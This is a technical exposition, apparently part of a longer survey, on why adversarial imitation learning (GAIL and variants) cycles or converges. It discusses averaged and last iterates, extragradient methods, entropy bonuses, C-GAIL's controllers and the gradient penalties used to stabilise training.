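The left side is what the player lost in round k by not using p*. When we sum over the rounds, the bracketed terms cancel except for the first and last, so the regret is at most (p_0 − p*)²/(2h) + hK/2. The same calculation bounds the reward player's regret. With q = 0.7, a start at p = 0.4 and w = 0, and h = 1/√K, the duality gap of the averaged pair is at most about 1.43/√K, or 0.014 after 10,000 rounds, even though the same simultaneous steps push the current pair outward.

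### The average over an orbit

In the continuous-time one-state game, dp/dt = w, so the average of w over a time T is (p(T) − p(0))/T. Similarly, dw/dt = q − p, so the average of q − p is (w(T) − w(0))/T. Both averages are zero over a complete orbit, so the time average of the pair (p, w) is the saddle point (q, 0). If T ends partway through an orbit, the averaged pair differs from the saddle point by an amount that shrinks as 1/T. On the orbit of radius 0.3, the averaged pair has a duality gap of at most 0.40/T. At T = 100 this bound is 0.004, while the current pair is still 0.3 from the saddle point.

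Cycling play does not always average to the equilibrium. Suppose each player always plays the best response to the other's latest move. At w = 1 the learner always takes action 1. The reward player answers with w = −1, the learner switches to action 2, and w returns to 1. The learner's average frequency is 0.5 instead of 0.7, and the averaged pair keeps a gap of 0.2. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes this failure in imitation, where a classifier that trains only on the imitator's current strategy can chase it indefinitely, whereas multiplicative weights has strong guarantees. GAIL's discriminator also trains on the newest learner data, but it takes small steps, so its parameters still partly reflect earlier rounds.

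One player can safely play best responses if it moves second in each round. It then does at least as well in every round as any fixed strategy would, so its regret is zero or negative, and only the other player needs a no-regret algorithm.

### Averaging in imitation learning

Syed and Schapire (2008), in *A game-theoretic approach to apprenticeship learning*, used this arrangement eight years before GAIL. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from other cars in a driving task. The reward player runs multiplicative weights over the features, shifting weight towards those on which the learner falls short of the expert. The policy player then solves the reinforcement-learning problem for the resulting reward. With n features, multiplicative weights has regret of order √(K log n) over K rounds, so the average policy's shortfall falls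 as √(log n / K) and grows only slowly with the number of features.

Syed and Schapire also show that the resulting policy may be substantially better than the expert, because the reward player can't give a feature negative weight. If the expert earns 0.5 on each of two features and another policy earns 0.8 and 0.7, the other policy beats the expert by at least 0.2 under every weighting. When the class of rewards contains the negative of each of its members, as in the one-state game, every such difference is penalised by some reward, and the learner's best strategy is to match the expert.

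Swamy and colleagues apply the no-regret argument to a wider family of games and give two ways to obtain a single policy. In their primal procedure, the policy player runs a no-regret algorithm and the discriminator plays a best response to each policy, so the payoff in each round is that policy's worst-case shortfall. The average of these shortfalls is small, so the smallest is too, and the procedure returns the policy that achieved it.

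The one-state game shows why checkpoints need to be evaluated against a fully trained discriminator. A circling learner matches the expert's frequency, q = 0.7, twice per turn, so training does produce good policies. But the payoff w(q − p) is zero both at those points and at p = 0.4 and p = 1, where w is zero and the learner is furthest from the expert. The payoff against a partly trained discriminator therefore doesn't identify the best checkpoint. Against a fully trained discriminator, the payoff is |q − p|, which is zero only when p = q.

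Their dual procedure gives the no-regret algorithm to the reward player, while the policy player plays a best response. Without regularisation, the policy would change abruptly as the reward changed. They therefore add an entropy bonus, average the rewards over all rounds and return the best response to that average. The bonus keeps this response close to the averaged policy but introduces an error proportional to the bonus's weight. An accuracy of δ per step therefore requires a weight of order δ and limits the shortfall over an episode of T steps to 2δT. For both procedures, the number of rounds is polynomial in 1/δ, T and the logarithms of the numbers of states and actions.

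AdRIL, a practical version of the dual procedure, keeps the learner's episodes from every earlier round. If no state ever recurs, its reward in round k is 1 on the expert's state-action pairs and proportional to −1/k on the learner's earlier pairs that do not match any of the expert's. The newest policy therefore does not dominate the reward. In tests on simulated robots, AdRIL performed better than GAIL on every task.

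These arguments treat the expert's occupancy measure as known, but a learner has only N demonstrations. Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, carry the difference through the derivation. Measured against the demonstrations, the average policy's worst-case gap is at most

(R_reward + R_policy)/K + max over r: |Σ (ρ_E(s,a) − ρ̂_E(s,a)) r(s,a)|

where ρ̂_E is the occupancy measure in the recorded data. Both players run no-regret algorithms, and the policy player also explores by assuming that poorly known actions are good. The two regrets together grow as √K. The last term doesn't depend on K at all. In the one-state game, 100 recorded actions estimate q = 0.7 with a standard error of about 0.046, and no amount of further training removes that error.

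A learner that does not know the environment's transition probabilities can estimate those as well. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, pair a no-regret reward player with a planner that keeps every transition model consistent with the data so far. In each round, the planner picks the policy and model that together give the highest return under the learned reward. The number of episodes needed for a gap of ε grows as σ²/ε², where σ² is the variance of the return, so nearly deterministic tasks need far fewer. The algorithm outputs an equal-weight mixture of the policies from all rounds.

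### Faster averages with two regularisers

The 1/√K rate reflects payoffs that are linear for both players. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, obtain a rate of 1/K by adding curvature on both sides. Their algorithm, Dually Regularized AIL, uses episodes of fixed length and the payoff

L(π, r) = J_r(π_E) − J_r(π) − (α/2) Σ_h (ω E_expert[r_h²] + (1 − ω) E_π[r_h²])

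J_r(π) is the expected return under r minus κ times the policy's KL divergence from a fixed reference policy, summed over the steps of the episode. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the reference policy is uniform over actions, this term is an entropy bonus up to a constant. The coefficient α sets the strength of the penalty on large rewards, and ω, between 0 and 1, divides that penalty between the expert's data and the learner's.

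Each episode consists of three steps:

1. Estimate the value of each action under the current reward, using least squares on all earlier transitions and working backwards from the end of the episode. Add a bonus to state-action pairs that the data cover poorly.
2. Set the new policy to be proportional to π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/κ), where Q is the estimated value, and run it for one episode.
3. Change the reward to favour the expert's data over the new episode. The update includes a cost for changing the reward on pairs already seen, and this cost builds up with the number of episodes, so later changes are smaller.

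After K episodes, the algorithm returns the uniform mixture of all K policies. With N expert trajectories, the duality gap of this mixture and the averaged reward is of order 1/K + 1/N with high probability, up to logarithmic factors. The result holds for both stochastic and deterministic experts.

The faster rate comes from curvature, which makes the loss from an error proportional to the error's square. If the estimated action values are off by e, the softmax policy in step 2 loses an amount proportional to e²/κ, because the regularised return is flat near its maximum. If e falls as 1/√k, the errors over 10,000 episodes add up to about 200, but their squares add up to only about 10. The quadratic penalty similarly limits the effect of sampling noise on the reward player, both from the learner's episodes and from the expert data, which the algorithm reuses throughout.

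The theorem bounds the gap in the regularised game, with α, κ and ω held fixed. Zhou and colleagues note that the rate does not carry over to the unregularised gap. With general policy classes and a stochastic expert, reaching an unregularised gap of ε takes about 1/ε² demonstrations in the worst case. The bound also shows how the faster rate can be lost. Its policy term requires about 1/(κε) episodes. If the regularisation shifts the solution by an amount proportional to κ, an unregularised gap of ε needs κ of order ε, and the requirement returns to about 1/ε². The theorem also does not cover the policy from episode K on its own.

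### Why a mixture is not an average of probabilities or weights

Mixing policies and averaging their action probabilities can lead to different paths as well as different returns. For example, in a two-step task, the agent goes left or right at each step, and the state at the second step records the first choice. Training has produced one policy that always goes left and one that always goes right. The mixture picks one of them at random at the start and follows it throughout, so it goes left-left half the time and right-right half the time. Averaging the action probabilities gives an agent that goes left or right with equal probability at each step. It takes each of the four possible paths a quarter of the time, including left-right and right-left, which neither policy takes.

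The single policy equivalent to the mixture weights each past policy by how often it visits the state:

π̄(a|s) = Σ_k ρ_k(s) π_k(a|s) / Σ_k ρ_k(s)

where ρ_k(s) is policy k's total occupancy of state s. In the state reached by going left, only the left-going policy has any weight, so π̄ goes left again. The plain average also counts what the right-going policy would do in a state that it never reaches.

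Averaging network weights gives a policy even less related to the mixture. Two networks can compute the same policy with their hidden units in a different order, and the average of their weights may compute a different policy. When a network outputs a steering angle, averaging a policy that passes an obstacle on the left with one that passes it on the right can produce a policy that drives into it. Swamy and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated flight through a forest. Their expert swerved around trees on either side, and learners trained to match its mean action crashed into the trees.

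A mixture is awkward to deploy. A GAIL run of 1,500 rounds would require storing 1,500 policy networks. Computing π̄ from its formula requires every past policy's occupancy of every state, which is impractical in a large environment. One can instead collect episodes from the mixture and train a single network to copy its actions, because the action frequencies in the pooled data match π̄, but this brings back the errors of supervised copying. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that mixtures also raise a safety concern, because the guarantee holds only on average over the draw and the policy that runs may be one of the bad ones.

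### Steps that look ahead

The extragradient method makes the current strategies converge by changing the update and leaving the payoff alone. Each player first takes a trial step, then returns to the old position and moves using the gradient measured at the trial point. In the one-state game this gives

p̂ = p + hw and ŵ = w + h(q − p)

p' = p + hŵ and w' = w + h(q − p̂)

When the learner is about to overshoot, the trial reward ŵ has already begun to fall, so the learner moves less. By substitution, each step multiplies the squared distance from the saddle point by 1 − h² + h⁴, which is below 1 for any h between 0 and 1. With h = 0.1, the distance shrinks by about 27% with each full turn around that point. A run that starts 0.3 away is about 0.002 away after 1,000 steps.

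The optimistic method avoids the second gradient measurement by assuming that the latest change in the gradient will repeat. Each player follows twice the current gradient minus the previous one, so the policy's update is p' = p + h(2w − w_previous). At h = 0.1, it shrinks the distance at almost the same rate as extragradient. Its practical advantage for imitation is that the agent doesn't have to run a trial policy in the environment.

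Neither method removes sampling noise. If the reward player again estimates p from 1,000 samples at each measurement, extragradient keeps fluctuating about one standard error (0.014) from the saddle point. More samples per round bring it closer, but smaller steps do not, because they reduce the damping and the effect of the noise in the same proportion.

Most convergence guarantees assume better information than a policy gets in imitation learning. Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, notes that optimistic and extragradient methods converge in matrix games when the players see full gradients. With bandit feedback, each player sees only the payoff of the action it took. Zhang studies this case in Markov games, where two players act in a changing environment, and stabilises learning with a penalty that grows without limit as any action's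 probability approaches zero. The duality gap of the current policies falls as t^(−1/4) after t steps, compared with roughly t^(−1/9) for the best earlier result under the same conditions. Halving the gap therefore takes 16 times as many steps, rather than about 500 times as many.

Zhang's proof assumes that the expected time to get from any state to any other stays below a fixed limit, whatever policies the players use. A robot that falls and can't get up violates this assumption. The reward player in imitation learning also differs from Zhang's second player because it assigns a reward to every state-action pair instead of choosing actions in the environment.

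### Constrained problems, where a multiplier acts as the reward

Constrained Markov decision processes are a closer match. The agent maximises one return while keeping others above given floors, as when a wireless network maximises its throughput subject to a minimum rate of connectivity. The standard approach turns this into a game with the payoff

V_main(π) + m(V_side(π) − b)

where b is the floor and m ≥ 0 is a Lagrange multiplier. The policy player maximises the payoff, and the multiplier player minimises it. While the policy falls below the floor, m rises, which increases the reward for the side objective. The multiplier thus does the job of the learned reward, and it can overshoot in the same way. On a constrained problem with just two actions, Lu and colleagues show the policy of a standard method oscillating while their own converges.

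The method adds an entropy bonus to the policy's objective and a quadratic penalty on m. In the one-state game, subtracting the penalty (κ/2)w² from the payoff changes the reward player's motion to dw/dt = q − p − κw. The eigenvalues then have real part −κ/2 for small κ, and simultaneous steps of size h converge if h < κ. The saddle point stays at p = q and w = 0, though an entropy bonus would generally move it.

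Each round of the method takes one natural-gradient step on the policy and one small step on the multiplier m. With the entropy bonus, each value of m has a single best policy, which changes smoothly with m. The proof uses this to show that a policy that starts close to the best one stays close as long as m changes slowly. Given an accurate starting policy, the method needs about 1/ε^3.5 policy-gradient evaluations to come within ε of the optimum. With n policy steps per multiplier step, the exponent becomes 2 + 3/2ⁿ, which approaches 2 as n grows. After the loop ends, the algorithm solves the regularised problem again for the final multiplier and returns that solution instead of the loop's last policy. In imitation learning, this would mean training a new policy on the final learned reward.

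*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) obtains a last-iterate guarantee by penalising the constraint violation instead of the multiplier. In the one-state game, the equivalent is to add (c/2)(q − p)² to what the policy player minimises. The policy then follows dp/dt = w + c(q − p), which damps the rotation and leaves the saddle point in place. This requires the policy to respond to its actual mismatch with the expert. That mismatch is easy to measure for a few constraints, but GAIL uses a discriminator because nobody can tabulate it over all states and actions.

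Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, treat the case where the agent must explore an unknown environment. They regularise both players with a weight κ and measure the distance Φ between the current pair and the regularised saddle point. After K rounds with step size h,

Φ_K ≤ e^(−hκ(K−1)) Φ_1 + accumulated errors

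The errors come from the finite step size, the estimated values and the limits of the policy class. The final policy's loss of return is at most a multiple of √Φ_K plus a bias proportional to κ. Keeping this bias small requires a small κ, which slows the contraction. For a finite environment without approximation error in the policy, the number of episodes needed to reach error ε grows as 1/ε⁶. This improves on an earlier rate of 1/ε¹⁴, but halving the error still takes 64 times as many episodes. In single runs on a small simulated problem, the unregularised version oscillated more than the regularised one over 15,000 updates.

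Imitation with n known features fits this template. The constraints require the learner to earn at least the expert's return on every feature, and the multipliers are the feature weights. The contraction towards the regularised saddle point still holds whenever the learned reward is a bounded weighted sum of known features and the errors stay under control. Turning that contraction into a guarantee for the original problem is harder, because Tran and colleagues' method and Lu and colleagues' regularised method both assume that some policy exceeds every minimum return by a positive margin, which limits how large the multipliers can become. If the task is to match the expert exactly, no policy has any margin. Allowing the learner to fall short by a tolerance creates one, because the expert's own policy then exceeds the lowered minimums. But the 1/ε⁶ bound also grows as the inverse sixth power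 of the margin, so halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by a further factor of 64.

Tran and colleagues' bound also grows at least as the fourth power of the number of constraints, which rules out a separate multiplier for each state-action pair in a large environment. GAIL avoids separate multipliers by using a neural network for the reward, but the payoff is then no longer concave in the reward player's parameters, and these proofs rely on a payoff that is linear in the multipliers before regularisation. The floors are also known in a constrained problem, whereas in imitation they are estimated from demonstrations and have the same sampling error that limits the average policy.

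## How an entropy bonus moves the resting point

Damping can bring the players to rest only at a point where both of their updates are zero. In adversarial imitation, the natural candidate is the state where the policy equals the expert's and D = 1/2 on every state-action pair. Luo and colleagues call this the desired state and argue that GAIL cannot converge to it when the entropy weight λ is positive, which is why they designed C-GAIL. Their conclusion holds for almost every expert, but how far the resting point moves depends on how the game limits the learned reward. In some games, the entropy bonus damps the rotation and the policy at rest still equals the expert's exactly.

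### The desired state under gradient flow

Luo and colleagues treat D(s,a) and π(a|s) as separate numbers for each state-action pair, not as outputs of neural networks, and let both follow their gradients in continuous time. With D as the probability of "expert", their equations are

dD(s,a)/dt = ρ_E(s,a)/D(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a)/(1 − D(s,a))

dπ(a|s)/dt = ρ_π(s) A(s,a)

Here ρ_π(s) is the policy's total occupancy of state s. The advantage A(s,a) is how much more reward the agent gets by taking action a in state s and then following π than by following π immediately. The reward in this calculation is −log(1 − D(s,a)) − λ log π(a|s), GAIL's learned reward plus the entropy bonus.

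At the desired state the discriminator's update is 2ρ_E − 2ρ_E = 0. The learned reward is log 2 everywhere, so without an entropy bonus all actions are equally good and the policy's update is zero too. With a bonus, the advantage is

A(s,a) = λ[−log π_E(a|s) − H(s) + γ(F(s,a) − F(s))]

where H(s) is the entropy of the expert's choice in state s, F(s,a) is the discounted entropy that the expert expects to collect from the next state on after taking a, and F(s) is the average of F(s,a) over the expert's actions. The bonus therefore pushes the policy towards actions that the expert rarely takes, and towards states where the expert acts more randomly.

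The proof by Luo and colleagues averages the current step's bonus over all actions, even though the current action is fixed. That bonus therefore cancels, leaving only the future terms, F(s,a) − F(s). With the missing term restored, the desired state is an equilibrium only if the expert already maximises entropy, for example by choosing uniformly among the same actions in every state. A deterministic expert does not meet this condition, because −log π_E(a|s) is infinite for an action that the expert never takes, so the bonus pulls the policy towards that action. Their formula wrongly makes the desired state an equilibrium in this case, because a deterministic expert's entropy is zero in every state.

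### The one-step model

To design a correction, Luo and colleagues reduce the problem to a single time step on which the agent is in state s with a fixed probability c. This removes the policy's influence on which states it visits. With x for D(s,a), y for π(a|s) and E for π_E(a|s), the equations become

dx/dt = cE/x − cy/(1 − x)

dy/dt = −c log(1 − x) − cλ log y − cλ

They then analyse each state-action pair on its own, but the equation for y omits the constraint that a state's action probabilities sum to 1. At the desired state with λ = 0, it gives dy/dt = c log 2 for every action, so all the probabilities rise together. This contradicts their corollary for the full problem, under which the policy is at rest there when λ = 0. With λ = 0.1, an action that the expert takes with probability 0.7 would come to rest at a "probability" of about 3.

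Subtracting the average rate over all actions from each action's rate restores the constraint. Any term that is the same for every action then drops out. At the desired state, this removes both the learned reward of log 2 and the constant −cλ, leaving

dπ(a|s)/dt = −cλ[log π_E(a|s) − average over actions of log π_E]

For an expert that chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the common action loses probability at a rate of 1.1cλ and the rare one gains it at the same rate. This shift comes entirely from the logarithm of the expert's probabilities.

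### The two controllers and the stability proof

In control theory, a controller is a term added to a system's equations to steer it towards a target. Luo and colleagues add one to each player's update:

- for the discriminator, −k(x − 1/2)
- for the policy, cλ log E + c log(1/2) + cλ + α(y/E − 1)

The discriminator's controller pulls D towards 1/2 with strength k. The first three terms of the policy's controller cancel the policy's update at the desired state, and the last term responds to deviations from the expert with strength α. If the probabilities must sum to 1, only cλ log E is needed for the cancellation.

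The proof computes the Jacobian at the desired state. Its rows are (−8cE − k, −2c) and (2c, (α − cλ)/E). A two-by-two matrix with a negative trace and a positive determinant has eigenvalues with negative real parts, so the controlled system converges from nearby starts. To secure both signs, Luo and colleagues assume that k is positive and that

(8c + k)(cλ − α) > 4c² and k² < 32c(cλ − α)

The first inequality contains a sign error. The off-diagonal entries add 4c² to the determinant, but the proof subtracts it. The correct determinant is 4c² + (8cE + k)(cλ − α)/E. When α ≤ cλ, the determinant is positive and the trace is negative for any E > 0 and k ≥ 0, so the theorem still holds, under much weaker conditions. For example, with c = 1, k = 1 and α = 0, the published conditions require λ > 0.44, but the theorem holds for any λ ≥ 0.

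The corrected calculation also shows that the system is stable without the controllers. The curvature of GAIL's logarithmic loss already damps the one-state game, as in Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem. The damping remains when the discriminator adjusts D directly instead of a raw score. With q = 0.7, λ = 0 and no controllers, the eigenvalues at the desired state are then −4.99 and −1.50 ± 2.04i. In this model, the entropy bonus changes where the players come to rest without making them less stable.

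### A linear reward keeps the policy in place

The one-state game with the payoff w(q − p) has no such curvature, and without an entropy bonus it cycles forever. When the policy player receives a bonus of weight λ, the gradient steps become

dp/dt = w − λ log(p/(1 − p)) and dw/dt = q − p

The second update is zero only at p = q, so the learner still matches the expert at the resting point. The first update is then zero only when w = λ log(q/(1 − q)), which is 0.085 for q = 0.7 and λ = 0.1. The bonus pulls the learner towards choosing at random, which makes it take action 1 too rarely, so w rises until it offsets the pull.

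The point is also stable. The eigenvalues solve μ² + μλ/(q(1 − q)) + 1 = 0, and for the same values they are −0.24 ± 0.97i. The swings shrink by almost 80% with each cycle, and simultaneous steps converge if h is below about 0.48. An entropy bonus can thus stop the cycling without biasing the policy.

The same holds over many steps. Ho and Ermon show by duality that with no penalty on the reward, the policy must match the expert's occupancy measure exactly, so an entropy bonus changes only the learned rewards.

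This argument holds only if rewards can be large enough to offset the bonus. If q = 0.9 and λ = 1, the reward player needs w = 2.2. If w is capped at 1, it stays at the cap and the learner settles at p = 0.73. For a deterministic expert, no finite reward is enough, because the bonus's pull grows without limit as p approaches 1. The error can still be tiny. With λ = 0.1 and w = 1, for example, the learner takes the expert's action with probability 0.99995.

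### A reward penalty lets the bonus shift the policy

If the game also has the quadratic penalty (κ/2)w², the reward settles at w = (q − p)/κ, and the players rest where

q − p = κλ log(p/(1 − p))

A nonzero reward now incurs a penalty, so the reward player chooses one only if the learner differs from the expert. The resting point must therefore lie some distance from the expert, because otherwise there would be no reward to oppose the entropy bonus. With q = 0.9, κ = 1 and λ = 0.1, p settles at about 0.776 and w at 0.124. For small weights the shift is proportional to κλ, so either the bonus or the penalty alone would leave p at q while still damping the rotation.

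GAIL's logarithmic loss also acts as a penalty on the reward. With this loss, the policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the expert minus λH, as Ho and Ermon show, and in the one-state game it rests where

log[(1 + q/p)/(1 + (1 − q)/(1 − p))] = λ log(p/(1 − p))

The table gives the learner's resting frequency p for an expert with q = 0.9.

| Entropy weight λ | Linear payoff, w between −1 and 1 | Quadratic penalty, κ = 1 | GAIL's logarithmic loss |
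|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.900 |
| 0.01 | 0.900 | 0.880 | 0.896 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.776 | 0.859 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.579 | 0.650 |

Ho and Ermon used an entropy bonus only on Reacher, where a weight of 0.001 slightly improved imitation from four demonstrations. The one-state game cannot predict how the resting point shifts on a robot arm, but it suggests that a weight this small has little effect. The bonus cannot explain any instability on their other tasks because they didn't use it there.

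Entropy bonuses cause a similar shift in other zero-sum games. When each player has one, the resting point is a quantal response equilibrium, where players favour better actions but still use the others. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) proves that the current strategies converge to this point, and that it is an approximate equilibrium of the original game when the bonus weight is small. *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) uses the weight to bound the distance between the two equilibria. In the one-state game, if the reward player mixes between w = −1 and w = 1, its bonus penalises any w other than zero. If both bonuses have weight 0.1, the learner rests at p = 0.88 instead of 0.9.

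For imitation, Swamy and colleagues give a bound that also covers training that stops early. If the players come within δ of equilibrium in the game with the bonus, the policy is within

Q√(2δ/λ) + λT(ln|A| + ln|S|)

of equilibrium in the original game. T is the episode length, |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states, and Q limits how much a small change of policy can alter the payoff. A larger λ makes it less costly to stop early but moves the target further from the expert. The weight that minimises the bound is proportional to δ^(1/3), and so is the resulting bound. Halving the bound therefore requires a δ eight times smaller.

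*IQ-Learn* (2021), which represents the reward and the policy with a single value function, also notes that the policy at a regularised saddle point is close to the expert's but may not equal it.

A regulariser that pulls towards the right policy avoids this shift. In *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021), players of rock-paper-scissors cycle without regularisation but converge exactly to the equilibrium when the regularisers are centred on it. Doing this in imitation would require the expert's policy, which supervised copying can estimate. Zhou and colleagues suggest using such a copy as the reference for their KL penalty. In the one-state game with q = 0.9, κ = 1 and λ = 0.1, if the copied policy takes action 1 with probability 0.85, replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty towards the copy moves the resting point from 0.776 to 0.877.

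### What C-GAIL changes in practice

The policy's controller contains log π_E(a|s), which can't be computed because the expert's policy is what the algorithm is meant to learn. C-GAIL therefore drops this controller and trains the policy as before. It keeps only the discriminator's controller, as a penalty of (k/2)(D − 1/2)² on both expert and learner data. Luo and colleagues state that this version has no convergence guarantee, even in the one-step model.

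The practical method also lacks the only term that corrected the entropy bonus's shift. If λ is positive, the penalty on D increases the shift because it weakens the reward that opposes the bonus. In the one-state game with q = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, the learner's resting frequency falls from 0.859 without the penalty to 0.850 at k = 1 and 0.78 at k = 10. With λ = 0, the desired state remains a resting point under the penalty.

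Entropy probably doesn't affect the main experiments. They use DAC, which Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. DAC's written objective includes an entropy term, but the algorithm trains the policy with TD3, a reinforcement-learning method for deterministic policies that has no entropy bonus. DAC also penalises the discriminator's slope, so the comparison measures what a pull towards D = 1/2 adds to an algorithm that already has some regularisation.

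Luo and colleagues ran both versions on five robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with four demonstrations and five random seeds per task. The table shows the mean return, its standard deviation across seeds, and how many million gradient steps were needed to reach 95% of the maximum return.

| Task | Return, DAC | Return, C-GAIL | Steps, DAC | Steps, C-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 5,098 ± 63 | 5,102 ± 6 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
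| Hopper | 3,521 ± 37 | 3,586 ± 9 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| Reacher | −10.6 ± 5.6 | −8.6 ± 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 3,268 ± 1,301 | 4,239 ± 43 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Walker 2D | 4,559 ± 303 | 5,913 ± 147 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

The controller helped most with consistency. It cut the spread between seeds on every task and reduced the range of oscillation during training more than threefold on Walker 2D and about tenfold on Ant. On Reacher, the return no longer spiked after reaching the expert's level. The gain in speed was large on Hopper and negligible on Walker 2D.

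A policy can earn a high return without behaving like the expert, so Luo and colleagues also compared the states that each visited. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the states in one set must move to match the other set. Measured over 100 episodes from each policy, C-GAIL's distance from the expert at the end of training was less than half of DAC's on all five tasks.

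The controller also helped ordinary GAIL. On Ant, the return rose from 2,087 to 2,411, compared with the expert's 2,408, and the standard deviation fell from 187 to 21. Results on five Atari games, with ten runs each, were mixed. The score rose from −7 to 429 on Q*bert, where the expert scored 599, but fell from 1,474 to 1,389 on Seaquest. On Pong, the score reached only 0.3, compared with the expert's 21.

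In another test, the return on Half-Cheetah fell from 5,362 to 4,837 when the controller was added to DiffAIL, a variant of GAIL based on diffusion models. The expert's return was 4,463, so the lower figure may reflect closer imitation.

The stability analysis only partly explains these gains. With ordinary GAIL, Luo and colleagues tried k = 0.1, 1 and 10, and all three generally brought the return close to the expert's sooner and with less oscillation. Near the desired state, the logarithmic loss already damps D at a rate of 8cE, and the penalty adds 2kcE. At k = 0.1, the penalty increases the damping by only 2.5%, so the improvement probably comes from behaviour further from that state.

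If expert and learner never visit the same state-action pairs, an unrestricted discriminator pushes D to 0 or 1. With a strong penalty of k = 10, the best D is 0.65 on expert pairs and 0.35 on learner pairs, which keeps GAIL's reward between 0.43 and 1.06. When k is 2 or less, the penalty sets no such limit. The experiments therefore support the penalty as a useful regulariser more than they confirm the theorem that inspired it. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* likewise lists C-GAIL among methods that stabilise training by improving the discriminator.

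### Feedback that does not need a target

Luo, Chen and Zhu (2026), in *Controlled-Minimax*, propose a controller that does not require the solution in advance. They differentiate the gradient equations to obtain each player's acceleration, then add terms that damp and couple the players' velocities. This feedback vanishes when the players stop, so a saddle point remains a resting point. By their theorem, the velocities decay exponentially near the saddle point if the damping is more than twice a bound on the payoff's second derivatives.

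However, players can stop moving without reaching the saddle point. Near that point, the velocity equations do not depend on the players' positions, so any position with zero velocity is a resting point. In the one-state game with linear payoff, a damping strength of 2.5 and no coupling term, players that start 0.3 from the saddle point stop about 0.28 away from it. In a Dirac-GAN simulation, the parameters did decay to the equilibrium, but the theorem alone does not explain why. The other experiments cover small synthetic datasets and image generation, not imitation learning.

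## Gradient penalties and other limits on the learned reward

The Dirac-GAN keeps circling because nothing flattens the discriminator once the generator reaches the data. A gradient penalty flattens it by penalizing steep slopes. One kind of penalty provably makes GAN training converge when it starts near the solution. Researchers have adopted gradient penalties from GANs for imitation learning, but a different kind often works best there, and it may help for reasons unrelated to cycling.

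### Penalties that push the slope to zero

Let d(x) be the discriminator's raw score. Mescheder and colleagues propose two penalties, and the discriminator subtracts one of them from its payoff:

R1 = (γ/2) × average over real data of ‖∇d(x)‖²

R2 = (γ/2) × average over generated data of ‖∇d(x)‖²

The gradient is with respect to the input x, and γ is the penalty strength, not the discount factor. Both penalties are zero-centred, so they push the gradient towards 0.

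In the Dirac-GAN the score is vx, so the slope is v everywhere and both penalties equal (γ/2)v². The discriminator's update gains the term −γv, and the eigenvalues at the equilibrium become

−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²)

where f is the function that the loss applies to the score. For the usual logarithmic loss f′(0) = 1/2, and for the linear Wasserstein loss it is 1. Any positive γ gives both eigenvalues negative real parts, so training converges from nearby starts if the steps are small enough.

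With the logarithmic loss and γ = 0.1, the eigenvalues are about −0.05 ± 0.50i. The oscillations shrink by almost half each cycle, and simultaneous steps converge if the step size h is below 0.4. At the critical strength γ = 2|f′(0)|, which is 1 for this loss, the rotation disappears and both eigenvalues equal −1/2. Stronger penalties slow training because they flatten the discriminator so much that the generator gets only a small gradient. At γ = 10, the slower eigenvalue is about −0.025, so part of the error takes 28 units of time to halve, compared with 14 at γ = 0.1.

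Mescheder and colleagues extend the result to general GANs in their Theorem 4.1, under three assumptions:

1. At the equilibrium, the generator reproduces the data distribution, and the score is zero on the data and in a small region around it.
2. The loss satisfies f′(0) ≠ 0 and f″(0) < 0, as the logarithmic loss does. A separate version of the proof covers the linear loss.
3. A small change to the discriminator's parameters either leads to an equivalent equilibrium discriminator or shows up, to second order, in the average of d² + ‖∇d‖² over the data. The discriminator must also be able to detect any small departure of the generator from the data distribution.

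With either penalty, simultaneous and alternating updates then converge exponentially from any start close enough to the equilibrium, provided the steps are small.

Unlike Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem, this one does not require the generator and the data to have the same support. Their damping term K depends on g, the gradient of the score with respect to the discriminator's parameters. In the Dirac-GAN, g is zero at the data point, but its derivative with respect to the input is 1 there, and the penalty adds a similar damping term built from that derivative. The penalty therefore damps parameter changes that alter the score's slope at the data but not its value there, and so do not affect the classification loss.

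The theorem is local, and it assumes exact averages and a generator that can match the data perfectly. An imitation learner usually has a few hundred recorded state-action pairs, and no policy with continuous actions can reproduce a finite set of isolated points. Mescheder and colleagues leave finite samples and generators that cannot match the data perfectly to future work.

In experiments on two-dimensional data, with four distributions and six network architectures, R1 and R2 performed similarly and slightly better than no penalty. R1 helped more on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where it kept training stable. Without a penalty, the generator soon produced only a narrow range of images.

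### Adding noise to the data

Instance noise is Gaussian noise added to both the real and the generated samples before the discriminator sees them. If its standard deviation is σ, the eigenvalues of the Dirac-GAN become

f″(0)σ² ± √(f″(0)²σ⁴ − f′(0)²)

With the logarithmic loss, f″(0) = −1/4, so the real part is −σ²/4 until the rotation disappears at σ² = 2. The noise spreads the single data point over a range of values, and a discriminator with a nonzero slope misclassifies some of the noisy samples, so flattening the slope lowers the classification loss. A learner's random actions have half the effect because they spread only the learner's samples.

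Instance noise adds damping only if the loss is curved at zero. With a linear loss, f″(0) = 0 and the noise adds none, whereas a zero-centred gradient penalty still does. Roth and colleagues had derived a zero-centred penalty as a local approximation to instance noise, and R1 and R2 are simplified versions of that penalty.

### Why WGAN and WGAN-GP fail on the Dirac-GAN

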